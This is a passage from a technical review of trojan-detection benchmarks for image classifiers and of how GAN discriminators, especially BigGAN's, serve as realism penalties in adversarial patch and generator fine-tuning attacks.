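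The ranking among the BigGAN methods is much less certain. People recognised the fork 98% of the time from the perturbed-activation patches but only 1% from the retrained generator's. Because the methods can differ this much on a single trojan, a different set of 12 trojans could change the order.

The multiple-choice format also makes some failures look like successes. TABOR scored highest on style trojans, although the researchers describe its pictures as essentially random noise. They suspect the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

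The task was easier than ordinary debugging, too, because each method was given the wrong label to investigate and, if the trojan affected only one kind of source image, that kind as well. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so a method that finds them may still miss weaker, accidental flaws.

### The 2024 competition

A competition then invited other researchers to improve on these results, as Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The score to beat was 49%, which was the score for all nine methods together. The competition report attributes it to the best single method, which had reached 47%.

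A team led by Yun set the new record by training BigGAN's generator to produce patches that cause the target error. They added a term to keep the patches from resembling the target class, and they also looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but a clean one did not. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' web page, ranks three other entries below it:

- FEUD, which finds a rough trigger by optimisation, describes it in words, and redraws it with a diffusion model.
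- TextCAVs, which ranks words by how strongly the concepts they name affect the network's output.
- Prototype Generation, which optimises pixels directly and assumes very little about what the trigger looks like.

The competition also included four secret trojans, all triggered by natural objects. The BigGAN entry and TextCAVs both identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. FEUD and Prototype Generation identified three each, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified one.

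TextCAVs generates no images, so finding these trojans did not require a generator. The two perfect entries both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helps separate the implanted flaw from everything else the network has learned about a class. Someone debugging an ordinary classifier has no version without the flaw to compare it with, so these scores probably overstate how well either method would do there.

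Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find each of the patch and natural-feature trojans with at least one method, but that style trojans remain very difficult. BigGAN patches are probably a poor fit for style trojans, because a style trigger changes the whole image and a patch adds only a local feature. Later contests have moved to other kinds of data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest that hid triggers in time-series forecasting models, where an image generator does not help.

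## What a GAN discriminator measures

Some attacks add BigGAN's discriminator to the loss to penalise unrealistic images. This works only if a high discriminator score means that an image is realistic. But a discriminator is trained for a narrower task, separating a set of photographs from one generator's output.

### The ideal discriminator under the original loss

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of real images at $x$, and $p_G(x)$ the density of generated ones. The discriminator tries to maximise

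$$\int \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\right] dx.$$

An ideal discriminator could give every image any score, so we can choose the best $D(x)$ for each image separately. The derivative of the expression in brackets with respect to $D$ is $p_{\text{data}}/D - p_G/(1-D)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)}.$$

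A score of 0.9 means that the image is nine times as likely among real images as among generated ones. The score doesn't measure how common the image is among real images.

Suppose photographs of a dog on a lawn are 1,000 times as common as photographs of a dog on a surfboard. The table gives the ideal discriminator's scores, with densities in arbitrary units.

| Image | Real density | Generated density | Ideal score |
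|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn, generated at the right rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Surfboard, generated at the right rate | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Lawn, generated too often | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| Surfboard, generated too rarely | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If the generator makes pictures of lawns and surfboards at the right rates, both get the same score. If it makes too many lawns and too few surfboards, the surfboards score higher. With a perfect generator, every image would score 0.5 and the discriminator would be useless for judging images. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) points out that trained GANs don't reach this state, so their discriminators still hold some information about what the generator gets wrong.

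An optimiser can therefore raise the score either by making the image more like a photograph or by making it less like the generator's usual output. An extremely odd image with a density of $10^{-9}$ under the distribution of real images and $10^{-12}$ under the generator's distribution would score 0.999.

Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the ideal discriminator doesn't need to be defined there, but a trained network still outputs a number. Attacks that change the generator's activations can produce images that are neither photographs nor ordinary BigGAN output, and the score has no theoretical interpretation for those images.

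### What changes with the hinge loss

BigGAN's discriminator gives an unbounded score instead of a number between 0 and 1, and trains with the hinge loss. It minimises

$$\int \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\max(0,\,1-D(x)) + p_G(x)\max(0,\,1+D(x)) \,\right] dx.$$

Between −1 and 1, the expression in brackets equals

$$p_{\text{data}} + p_G + (p_G - p_{\text{data}})\,D,$$

which is a straight line in $D$. If the real density is larger, the line slopes down and the best score is 1. If the generated density is larger, it slopes up and the best score is −1. Going beyond either end never lowers the loss. The ideal discriminator is therefore

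$$D^*(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(p_{\text{data}}(x)-p_G(x)\right),$$

as Lim and Ye (2017), in *Geometric GAN*, showed. Where the densities are equal, any score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

This score no longer contains the ratio. An image that is 1% more likely among real images than among generated ones gets a 1, and so does an image that is 1,000 times more likely. If the generator never makes a certain image, every score of 1 or more gives the same loss, so an increase from 1 to 10 has no defined meaning.

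A trained network's output changes smoothly, and many of its scores fall between or beyond these values. Higher scores may well go with better images, but no formula converts them into probabilities. A sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-D})$, turns them into numbers between 0 and 1, but it would map the ideal scores of 1 and −1 to 0.73 and 0.27 whatever the true ratio was.

Azadi and colleagues had this problem with SAGAN, the earlier ImageNet generator on which Brock and colleagues based BigGAN. They added one layer to SAGAN's trained discriminator and trained that layer with a log loss on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. The layer's output estimates the ratio as well as the discriminator's existing features allow. The same method could be used to estimate the ratio from BigGAN's discriminator.

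### How the discriminator uses the class

BigGAN's discriminator for 128-pixel images passes the image through six residual blocks, which produce a 4 by 4 grid with 1,536 channels in the main configuration. It replaces negative values with zero and adds up each channel over the 16 positions. This gives a feature vector $h(x)$ of 1,536 numbers, and the score for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$D(x,y) = v_y \cdot h(x) + u \cdot h(x) + b.$$

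Here $v_y$ is a learned vector for the class, and $u$ and $b$ are the same for all classes. The dot product $v_y \cdot h(x)$ measures how well the image's features match the class, and the remaining terms give a score that doesn't depend on the class.

Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, derived this form from the original log loss. The ideal log ratio for an image and its label splits into two parts:

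$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x,y)}{p_G(x,y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_G(y\mid x)}.$$

The image part compares how often $x$ occurs among real and generated images. The label part compares how strongly $x$ implies the label $y$ in the two sets. Miyato and Koyama assume that both label probabilities come from an ordinary classifier's final layer, applied to the same features. The label part is then a dot product between the features and a class vector, minus a difference of two normalising constants that don't depend on $y$. Miyato and Koyama include this difference in the class-free score, so even in theory that score doesn't measure only the image part.

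Miyato and Koyama derived the projection discriminator using the log loss but trained it with the hinge loss, and Brock and colleagues later trained BigGAN with the hinge loss too. BigGAN's discriminator therefore has the form of a sum of two log ratios, but the hinge loss doesn't train it to estimate them. *Mining GOLD Samples for Conditional GANs* (2019) uses the same two-part sum to measure how far a conditional GAN's density is from the real one, and computes the parts from two branches of the discriminator.

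The design outperformed two alternatives when Miyato and Koyama computed the Fréchet Inception Distance within each ImageNet class. The distance was 103.1 with their design, 141.2 when the discriminator appended the class to its features, and 260.0 with an auxiliary classifier like the one in Song and colleagues' GAN. By the end of training, the version with the auxiliary classifier could make only one image for most classes. Miyato and Koyama suggest that such a classifier rewards images that are especially easy to classify.

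Someone who wants to judge a picture without assigning it to a class can give all 1,000 classes equal weight. Because the score is linear in the class vector, the result is exactly the average of the 1,000 class scores:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{y} D(x,y) = (\bar v + u)\cdot h(x) + b,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the class vectors. The class-free score remains, along with a match to this average vector, which need not be zero.

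The class-free score alone would be less meaningful than the average over classes, because the split between it and the class match is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every $v_y$ and subtracting it from $u$ changes the class-free score but leaves every $D(x,y)$, and so their average over classes, unchanged.

But that average gives the score for the correct label only a thousandth of the weight. For a picture of a bus, the other 999 scores are for wrong labels. The discriminator rarely receives a bus with a wrong label in training, so most of those scores are based on little training compared with the score for "bus".

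### Memorised photographs

All these formulas assume that the discriminator learns from the true density of real images, but it has only a finite set of photographs. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a discriminator trained this way an empirical discriminator, to distinguish it from the ideal one. With unlimited capacity and training, an empirical discriminator could score the training photographs as real and everything else as generated.

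Brock and colleagues concluded that BigGAN's discriminators had memorised the training set. They tested discriminators from before training collapsed and measured what share of real photographs each classified as real. Accuracy was above 98% on ImageNet's training photographs but only 50% to 55% on its validation photographs, which the discriminators had not seen. Both sets show the same kinds of scene, so a discriminator that had learned what photographs in general look like should have scored similarly on both.

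*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* describes the discriminator's accuracy on validation photographs as no better than random guessing. A commenter in *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize*, a LessWrong discussion, compares it to flipping a coin. The comparison is exact only if the discriminator also accepts about half of the generated images, but it probably rejected nearly all of them, since its loss approached zero during training.

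Suppose the discriminator accepts 50% of new photographs and 2% of generated images. Acceptance is then good evidence that an image is real, because the discriminator is 25 times as likely to accept a new photograph as a generated image. Rejection is weak evidence that an image is fake, because the discriminator rejects generated images only about twice as often as new photographs. A realism penalty based on these scores would therefore apply to about half of new photographs, however natural they look.

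Brock and colleagues reply that memorising is compatible with the discriminator's purpose, which is to distil the training data and provide a useful training signal for the generator, not to generalise. This is reasonable for training, because the discriminator is updated twice for each generator update. If the generator produces bad images that score well, the discriminator's next updates lower their scores.

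The reply doesn't help someone who reuses the trained discriminator to score realism. An attack always produces new images, so the discriminator has to generalise. If its weights are frozen, it can't be corrected when the attack finds an unrealistic image with a high score.

Brock and colleagues also saw this danger when they froze the discriminator partway through training and kept updating the generator. The generator collapsed immediately, learning to make bad images that the frozen discriminator scored as real. The discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. With the hinge loss, this means that generated images were scoring around 300, when a score of 1 already counts as fully real.

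Most attacks don't change the generator's weights, so they have much less freedom to exploit the discriminator. We therefore can't judge from the experiment how bad the problem is in an attack.

A discriminator that judges realism better might also be less effective at training the generator. Brock and colleagues tried a smaller discriminator and dropout, which randomly switches off some of its features, and both made training worse. A penalty on the discriminator's gradients prevented collapse but lowered the Inception Score by 20% to 45%, depending on the penalty's strength. None of the regularisation methods they tested raised the discriminator's accuracy on validation photographs above the 50% to 55% range.

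### Small changes that raise the score

A discriminator is an image classifier with two classes, "real" and "generated", so the dot-product argument for why small pixel changes fool classifiers also applies to it. An attacker who adds the discriminator's score to the loss might only be adding a second network to fool.

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, trained discriminators to resist such changes. For each generated image, they looked for the small change $v$ that most altered the score, and added a penalty for the difference:

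$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_z \max_{\|v\| < \delta}\left(D(G(z)) - D(G(z)+v)\right)^2.$$

Solving for the worst $v$ exactly would be too slow, so they took one step in the direction of the discriminator's gradient. A second version penalises changes in the discriminator's last layer of features instead of changes in its score.

The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance of generators trained with the original log loss. The gradient penalty is an earlier method that also keeps the discriminator's score from changing too fast.

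| Training of the discriminator | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.25 | 34.63 |
| Gradient penalty | 30.22 | 19.61 |
| Penalty on changes in the score | 24.06 | 12.04 |
| Penalty on changes in the features | 24.50 | 12.15 |

Zhou and Krähenbühl also compared four options on CIFAR-10 in 55 randomly chosen set-ups with different losses, network designs and training settings. The penalty on features gave the best generator in 37 of them, and ordinary training in only one.

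One explanation is that generators exploit weaknesses in ordinary discriminators, and have to make better images once those weaknesses are removed. *Rob-GAN* (2018) proposes that a generator can "cheat" a discriminator this way, and *Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) argues that a fragile discriminator misleads the generator's training. However, Zhou and Krähenbühl don't report how often small changes fooled their ordinary discriminators. Their penalties also make the training loss smoother, which could improve the generator even if it never exploited a weakness.

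Spectral normalisation gives BigGAN's discriminator some protection by rescaling each weight matrix so that the matrix can't stretch any input by more than a fixed factor. *Rob-GAN* suggests that this implicitly makes a discriminator more robust. But the limit applies to each layer separately, and residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, so a small change can still grow as it passes through the network.

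The risk probably depends on where in BigGAN the attack makes its changes. A search over latent vectors has few ways to make the fine changes that fool classifiers, but an attack on BigGAN's last layers could raise the discriminator's score without making the picture more natural.

### Using the score to filter generated images

The best evidence that discriminators are useful judges comes from filtering a generator's ordinary samples. Azadi and colleagues generate many images and keep each one with probability

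$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)},$$

where $M$ is the largest value of the ratio over all images. If $M$ is 10, for example, an image with a ratio of 10 always survives and an image with a ratio of 1 survives one time in ten. With the ideal discriminator, and a generator that can make every kind of real image, the surviving images would follow the distribution of real ones exactly.

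In practice, the researchers estimated $M$ from 10,000 samples and found that this rule rejected almost every image. In a test on 20,000 images, 98.9% had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. They therefore shifted the probabilities so that the top fifth of each batch had a better than even chance. This made the correction inexact but left enough images to use.

They tested the method on SAGAN and on a version that they had trained further, using 50,000 images each time.

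| Generator | Inception Score, unfiltered | Inception Score, filtered | FID, unfiltered | FID, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 52.3 | 61.4 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| SAGAN, trained further | 62.4 | 76.1 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance, which penalises lost variety, improved along with the Inception Score, which suggests that the filter wasn't simply keeping easy, typical images. Azadi and colleagues also looked at the 100 images with the highest chance of survival and the 100 with the lowest, and thought the high-scoring ones looked considerably better. The filter did make mistakes, since some images that an Inception classifier couldn't recognise had a high chance of survival.

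This success is compatible with the memorisation that Brock and colleagues found in BigGAN. The filter only has to rank generated images against each other, not recognise new photographs, and the discriminator trained on millions of images from the same generator. An attack may benefit in the same way if it stays close to the generator's ordinary samples, but it loses this advantage as it moves far from them.

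Later methods use the estimated ratio to change the rule for accepting or resampling images, or to improve each sample by following the discriminator's gradient, according to *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021). *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) follows the gradient because filtering can only choose among images that the generator already makes. Following the gradient is closer to what an attacker does with a discriminator, and it gives small, misleading changes more opportunity to raise the score. According to *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the filtering methods depend heavily on a near-ideal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee. That paper instead uses a separate model to estimate the ratio from samples.

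The way an attack uses the discriminator's score can also affect the variety of images it finds. Azadi and colleagues compared their random filter with a fixed threshold on artificial data grouped in 25 clusters. The random filter raised the share of good points from 70% to 90% and still covered nearly all the clusters. A threshold that kept the same number of points missed 5 clusters, even after extra training of the discriminator. Without that training, the threshold produced the most good points in the clusters it covered, but it covered only 4. An attack that maximizes the score resembles the threshold more than the random filter, so it may keep producing the same few kinds of image and miss errors on other realistic images.

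## The discriminator inside an attack: fixed penalty and training partner

A patch that makes a network classify an image as a pufferfish reveals little if the patch itself looks like a pufferfish. In *One Thing to Fool Them All*, the first version of the paper on BigGAN patches, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021) therefore wanted each patch to look like some other object, such as a crane. They used networks as stand-ins for human judgement, since a person can't assess the patch at every optimisation step. One of these networks was a BigGAN discriminator with frozen weights.

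### The disguise loss

Let $a$ be the patch, resized to fill a whole image. The attack's loss includes the penalty

$$R = w_1\,\mathrm{TV}(a) + w_2 \log\left(1+e^{-D(a)}\right) + w_3\, H(C(a)) + w_4 \log C(y_{\text{targ}} \mid a).$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator, $C$ is a second classifier that is not under attack, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the strength of each term.

The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Lowering it removes the fine static that pixel attacks tend to produce. A plain grey square has a total variation of zero, so this term can't make the patch look like an object.

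The next term is the discriminator's logistic loss, written here in its usual form. Under the hinge loss, the ideal discriminator score is −1 for a generated image and 1 for a real one. The logistic loss is 1.31 when the patch scores −1, 0.31 when it scores 1, and 0.007 when it scores 5, so the attack can still reduce this loss slightly by raising a score that already counts as real.

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the second classifier, $C$, is. It is zero when $C$ puts all its probability on one class, and about 6.9 when $C$ spreads it evenly over 1,000 classes. Minimising the entropy pushes the patch towards a clear example of some class. The researchers don't choose that class, so the crane came from the optimisation.

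A perfect picture of a pufferfish would also have low entropy. The last term rules this out by rewarding the attack for lowering the probability that $C$ gives to the target class. This term has no lower limit, and reducing the probability from one in 100,000 to one in a million improves the loss as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%. If $w_4$ is large, the optimiser may keep lowering the probability after the image has stopped resembling the target class.

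BigGAN's discriminator also takes a class as input, but nobody knows in advance what the patch will depict. Casper and colleagues therefore give it a uniform class vector, with equal weight on all 1,000 classes. As a result, the score for "crane" has almost no influence, even when the patch shows a perfect crane. Weighting the class scores by $C$'s probabilities would be one way to give the "crane" score more influence in that case.

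The second classifier is a pair of adversarially trained ResNet50s. Casper and colleagues judged that these gave more interpretable patches, and suggest that adversarial training leads networks to learn features closer to those people use. An ordinary classifier would also work poorly in this role, because faint pixel changes can be enough to change its output. (The paper gives the training limits as 4 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 3 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but these are probably swapped, since 3 is the usual $\ell_2$ limit on ImageNet and 4/255 is a common $\ell_\infty$ limit.) BigGAN's discriminator had no adversarial training of this kind, so it may have the same weakness.

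For region and generalized patch attacks, Casper and colleagues added one more term, the LPIPS distance between the altered picture and the original, to keep the change subtle.

The discriminator and the second classifier both receive only the patch, not the photograph that contains it. Their loss terms therefore don't penalise a hard edge around the patch or an implausible setting, so a convincing crane can score well even when it is pasted onto a bath towel.

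### A crane that the network takes for a pufferfish

The attack term requires the target classifier to detect a pufferfish in the photograph, while the last disguise term requires the second classifier not to detect one in the enlarged patch. An optimiser can satisfy both only if something differs between the two cases. That could be the size of the patch, its surroundings, or the features that the two classifiers use.

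Casper and colleagues printed the crane patch and photographed it next to a pair of sunglasses, and the network classified the photo as a pufferfish. They suspect this happened because of the patch's size. They think the patch clearly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as one when it fills the whole image. But they see colours and patterning in it that resemble a pufferfish. When the patch shrinks, the fine details of the crane may fade and leave the pufferfish-like pattern more prominent.

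They accept that a patch is less disguised the more it resembles its target class, and that such a patch is arguably not adversarial. They add that people find these resemblances more easily when they know the target class. A fair test of the disguise would therefore show the patch, at its size in the photograph, to people who don't know the target. The disguise loss does not cover the patch at that size, because it uses only the enlarged patch.

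### Which discriminator it was

Casper and colleagues took their generator from Hugging Face's conversion of the released BigGAN models. The conversion has no discriminator because the release did not include its weights, so the discriminator in the attack probably came from a different training run.

Casper and colleagues may have taken their discriminator from a PyTorch version of BigGAN that Brock published in March 2019, but this is unconfirmed. It is a plausible source because Dunn and colleagues used its trained networks for their fine-tuning, which requires a discriminator as well as a generator. According to Synced's *BigGAN Trained With Only 4 GPUs!* (2019), training this version takes four to eight graphics cards.

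The training run matters because a discriminator learns to recognise the output of one particular generator. A discriminator from another run may miss flaws peculiar to the generator in the attack, and it may give a patch a high score merely because the generator it was trained with would not have made it. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's discriminators memorise the training photographs, which could make the scores even less reliable.

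### What the ablation can tell

The 2021 version of the paper compared 200 patches made by the full method with 200 patches optimised directly in pixels. Casper and colleagues started the pixel patches from generator outputs but optimised them without the generator or the disguise terms, so the comparison could not separate the generator's effect from that of the disguise terms. They measured a patch's interpretability by the second classifier's confidence in it. The full method trains patches to raise that confidence, and the researchers call its higher score unremarkable.

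In that comparison, the full method's patches also fooled the target classifier more on average when inserted digitally. When printed, the best pixel patches did better, with a mean target-class confidence of 0.474 versus 0.312 for the full method, though both varied widely between photographs.

The 2022 version added an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. It compared seven methods, with 250 disguised attacks per method and 100 source images for each attack. They included:

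- the full method, with the generator and every disguise term;
- the same method without the discriminator term;
- the generator with no disguise terms;
- the pixel attack that starts from a generator output.

Casper and colleagues estimated how realistic each patch looked from Inception-v3's confidence in the patch's own label, such as "crane". Inception-v3 was a better choice than the second classifier because it took no part in making the patches. The full method and the method without the discriminator term did best, so the ablation did not show a separate benefit from the discriminator.

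It did not show that the discriminator was useless either, because Inception-v3's confidence is a poor measure of realism, which the discriminator term is meant to improve. A clean drawing of a crane could get high confidence, while a real photograph of a crane half hidden by reeds could get low confidence. The measure is also close to the entropy term, which already rewards patches that a classifier labels confidently. If the discriminator made the lighting or the feathers more convincing without making the bird easier to recognise, Inception-v3's confidence might not change.

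Casper and colleagues preferred the full method's patches by eye and judged them the best disguised. This is weak evidence for the discriminator term, because they had designed the method. Their preference would be stronger evidence if the judges didn't know which method had made each patch. "Best disguised" also mixes two properties, since a patch can hide its target class well and still look artificial.

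One could test the discriminator term's effect on realism directly by generating patches from the same starting points with and without it, matching them by how well they fool the target classifier, and asking people which look more like photographs. Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison for generated digits.

The discriminator also played no part in the copy/paste experiments, including the one where a traffic light made the network label a bee as a fly, because Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms there.

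### Letting the discriminator keep learning

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn and colleagues kept training the discriminator during the attack so that any weakness the attack exploited could be corrected. Their attack changes the generator's weights and produces a new generator whose ordinary output fools the target classifier.

At each step, the generator makes a batch of images from random latent vectors and chosen classes. The discriminator scores them for realism, and the target classifier, whose weights stay fixed, labels them. Training then updates the generator's weights to raise the realism score and make the attack on the classifier more successful. The discriminator continues to train on real photographs and the generator's latest images.

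If $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the attack losses for an image $x$ with intended class $y$ are

$$\ell_{\text{untargeted}} = f_y(x) - \max_{c\neq y} f_c(x), \qquad \ell_{\text{targeted}} = \max_{c\neq t} f_c(x) - f_t(x),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class that a targeted attack aims for. Each loss is negative once the attack succeeds.

The discriminator also receives the class $y$, which pushes the generator to keep producing a bus when the input is "bus". In the patch attack, the discriminator doesn't have this effect, because the class vector is uniform and so specifies no particular class.

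### Opposed gradients

Adding the ordinary GAN loss to the attack loss worked badly. Dunn and colleagues found out why by scaling the two gradients to length 1 and taking their dot product at each training step. The dot product is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions. With so many weights, the dot product of two random directions would rarely be further from zero than 0.001. When training started from random weights, the measured value moved towards −1.

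When the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, any small step that improves one loss makes the other worse. Adding the gradients produces a step that improves only the loss with the larger gradient. Dunn and colleagues made three changes to reduce this problem.

The researchers started from a generator that already made realistic images. The gradients then conflicted much less, and the images looked better to them. They reason that if adversarial examples exist near almost every image, a search that begins among realistic images is more likely to find realistic ones.

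They also replaced the sum with a product:

$$\ell = s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(v) = \begin{cases} 1+e^{v} & \text{if } v \le 0,\\ 2+v & \text{if } v > 0.\end{cases}$$

The function $s$ is linear for positive losses and flattens out towards 1 for negative ones, so once an image fools the classifier by a comfortable margin, making the classifier more confident in its mistake brings almost no further reward.

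For example, if the ordinary loss is 1 and the attack fails by a margin of 5, the product rule gives the ordinary gradient a weight of 7 and the attack gradient a weight of 3. If the attack instead succeeds by a margin of 5, the weights are about 1 and 0.02, so nearly all of the update goes towards realism.

Even so, the images became noticeably unrealistic as the share that fooled the classifier rose quickly to almost 100%. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the product loss on only some of the training steps, chosen at random, and the ordinary GAN loss, which serves realism alone, on the rest. They call the probability of an attack step the attack rate, and set it to 0.1 for most of their experiments. A higher rate favours fooling the classifier over realism.

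### Fine-tuning BigGAN

Dunn and colleagues used Brock's PyTorch version of BigGAN to attack ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet50. In the untargeted attack, over 99% of the generated images fooled the classifier within 40 gradient steps, whereas training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps. If the attack rate was 0.1 here too, only about four of the 40 steps used the attack loss.

Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen wrong label. The targets included "tabby cat", "slug", "orange" and "church".

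Image quality dropped sharply, with the Inception Score typically falling from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues compare this to going from slightly better than the best ImageNet generators of mid-2018 back to the level of those from mid-2017.

The Inception Score is an awkward measure for adversarial images because it depends on a classifier's labels. If an attack on ResNet-152 also fools the Inception classifier, the score can fall even though the images look fine. But this effect alone seems too small to explain the drop. If 10% of the images fooled the Inception classifier into confidently giving them all the same target label, and the rest stayed as they were, the score would fall only from 70 to about 63. Unless the attack fooled the Inception classifier on a far larger share, the remaining images must have become much harder to classify or much less varied.

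No human judges checked the labels of the ImageNet images. The 99% figure is therefore the share of images that the classifier labels as something other than the intended class, and some of these images may no longer show that class. Given that loss of quality, the share of true adversarial examples could be much lower.

Dunn and colleagues speculate that with much longer fine-tuning, the discriminator would learn to restore some of the lost realism. This is plausible, because 40 or 100 steps give it very little time to adapt. But it is untested on ImageNet, and the attack loss would keep working against realism.

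### Label checks on handwritten digits

The evidence is better for handwritten digits, where fine-tuning ran for 45,000 steps and people checked the results. Dunn and colleagues attacked a classifier with a certified defence, apparently one of the two that Song and colleagues had attacked by latent search. The generator was a small GAN with an auxiliary classifier, not BigGAN.

People gave the intended label to an average of 80% of the images that fooled the classifier in the untargeted attack, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues' latent search. Against an ordinary classifier, 90% of the fine-tuned generator's images kept their label.

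Before fine-tuning, the generator already made some digits that the certified classifier got wrong, but people gave the intended label to only 66% of them. Most of the rest were the generator's own failures, such as a supposed 3 that didn't look like one. After fine-tuning, the generator made many more digits that the classifier got wrong, and a higher share of these were genuine classifier errors.

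Fine-tuning also did little harm to realism. In one test, workers saw nine digits from the training set and one generated by a computer, and tried to pick out the generated one. They missed it 50% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 53% before. Perfectly realistic images would go undetected 90% of the time, so workers could often tell the generated digits from real ones. When people compared a generated digit with a real one, they judged the generated digit more realistic 24% of the time, close to the 21.8% for latent search.

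To check that the generator was not copying its training data, the researchers took ten generated images that looked similar to training digits and measured each one's distance to the nearest training digit. The shortest distance was 0.838 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, whereas attacks on digits are typically limited to about 0.1.

When the researchers tried the images on the other classifiers, between 1.3% and 67.8% fooled them, depending on the pair. One certified classifier was weak against all the generators, so the result depended heavily on which classifier received the images.

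### Attacking again after adversarial training

Fine-tuning a generator can respond to a defence by creating new kinds of image, which a search through a fixed generator can't do. Dunn and colleagues tested this on digits in repeated rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original generator against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, added 80,000 images from that copy to the training data, and trained the classifier until its accuracy was almost 100%.

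The next fine-tuned generator still fooled the classifier. In the early rounds, the share of its images that did so rose to over 80%, and the pattern was the same 30 rounds later. By contrast, adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' latent search.

The experiment is weaker because it used an attack rate of 0.4 instead of 0.1, which does less to keep the images realistic, and because the human label checks did not cover these rounds. If about a fifth of the images had changed class, as in the attack on the certified classifier, the classifier would have been right on some of the attack's apparent successes. Training on those images with their intended labels would also have taught the classifier wrong labels.

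The comparison with latent search was also uneven. In the latent-search experiment, the classifier trained for only 300 steps on batches of 64 images, with new adversarial images at every step. In the fine-tuning experiment, each new generator had 5,000 steps to attack a classifier with frozen weights. Dunn and colleagues showed that one round of adversarial training on a generator's images gives no lasting protection against a newly fine-tuned generator, but they did not rule out a defence that would.

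A fine-tuned generator is also fast to use, because each new image takes one pass through the network and no further optimisation. Dunn and colleagues put the speed-up over latent search at 400 to 2,000 times, not counting the time spent fine-tuning.

### Generators trained to make perturbations

Other attacks train a generator from the start to fool a classifier. In AdvGAN (2018), the generator produces a small perturbation to add to an existing image, while a discriminator learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The original image supplies the label and most of the realism, so the discriminator has an easier job than in BigGAN, but the attack can't make entirely new images. AT-GAN (2019) can, and it penalises the generator for moving away from what it would have produced for the same latent vector before the attack. Dunn and colleagues object that staying close to the old output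 doesn't guarantee that the result is near any realistic image. A 2019 attack on digits by Sharif and colleagues was closer to their own. Dunn and colleagues report that it succeeded 8.34% of the time against a strong classifier, but only 0.83% of the time after Sharif and colleagues kept just the digits that people could probably read.

### Choosing a realism penalty

The penalties in these attacks measure different things, and only the discriminators try to measure realism directly.

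| Penalty | What it compares the image with | What it can miss or wrongly penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Nothing but the image's own neighbouring pixels | Rates a blank square above any photograph |
| LPIPS | One reference image | Penalises a realistic new object, and keeps any flaws in the reference |
| Entropy of adversarially trained classifiers | The classes they have learned | Accepts a clear drawing, and penalises a cluttered photograph |
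| Frozen discriminator | Photographs and a generator's earlier output | Can't correct a high score for an unrealistic image |
| Discriminator still in training | Photographs and the attack's latest output | Needs many images and enough time to learn |

LPIPS is useful when the attacker wants to change an existing picture as little as possible. It is of little use for a patch made from scratch, which has no obvious reference picture. Using the generator's first output as the reference would bring back the problem that Dunn and colleagues found in AT-GAN, because the patch would have to stay near an arbitrary starting picture.

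Adversarially trained classifiers need no reference image, and they reward a patch for being recognisable as something. Recognisability may matter more for a disguise than photographic quality. That would fit the ablation, in which removing the discriminator made no clear difference. But the ablation did not test LPIPS or a discriminator that keeps learning as a replacement, so it doesn't show how the penalties compare.

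Training the discriminator during the attack addresses the main weakness of a frozen one, but it suits some attacks better than others. Dunn and colleagues' generator makes many different images, so the discriminator can learn which features they share that photographs lack. Casper and colleagues optimise one patch at a time. A discriminator trained on photographs and that single patch could learn to recognise the patch itself and reject it however realistic it became, so a frozen discriminator is the simpler option for this attack.

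## Images BigGAN cannot make, and what a failed attack shows

No discriminator, whether frozen or still being trained, can help an attack find errors on images that the generator never makes. If a classifier fails on buses lying on their sides, and BigGAN can't draw a bus in that position, a search through BigGAN's images will miss the failure however long it runs. When such a search finds no errors, the classifier may be robust, or it may fail only on images BigGAN can't make.

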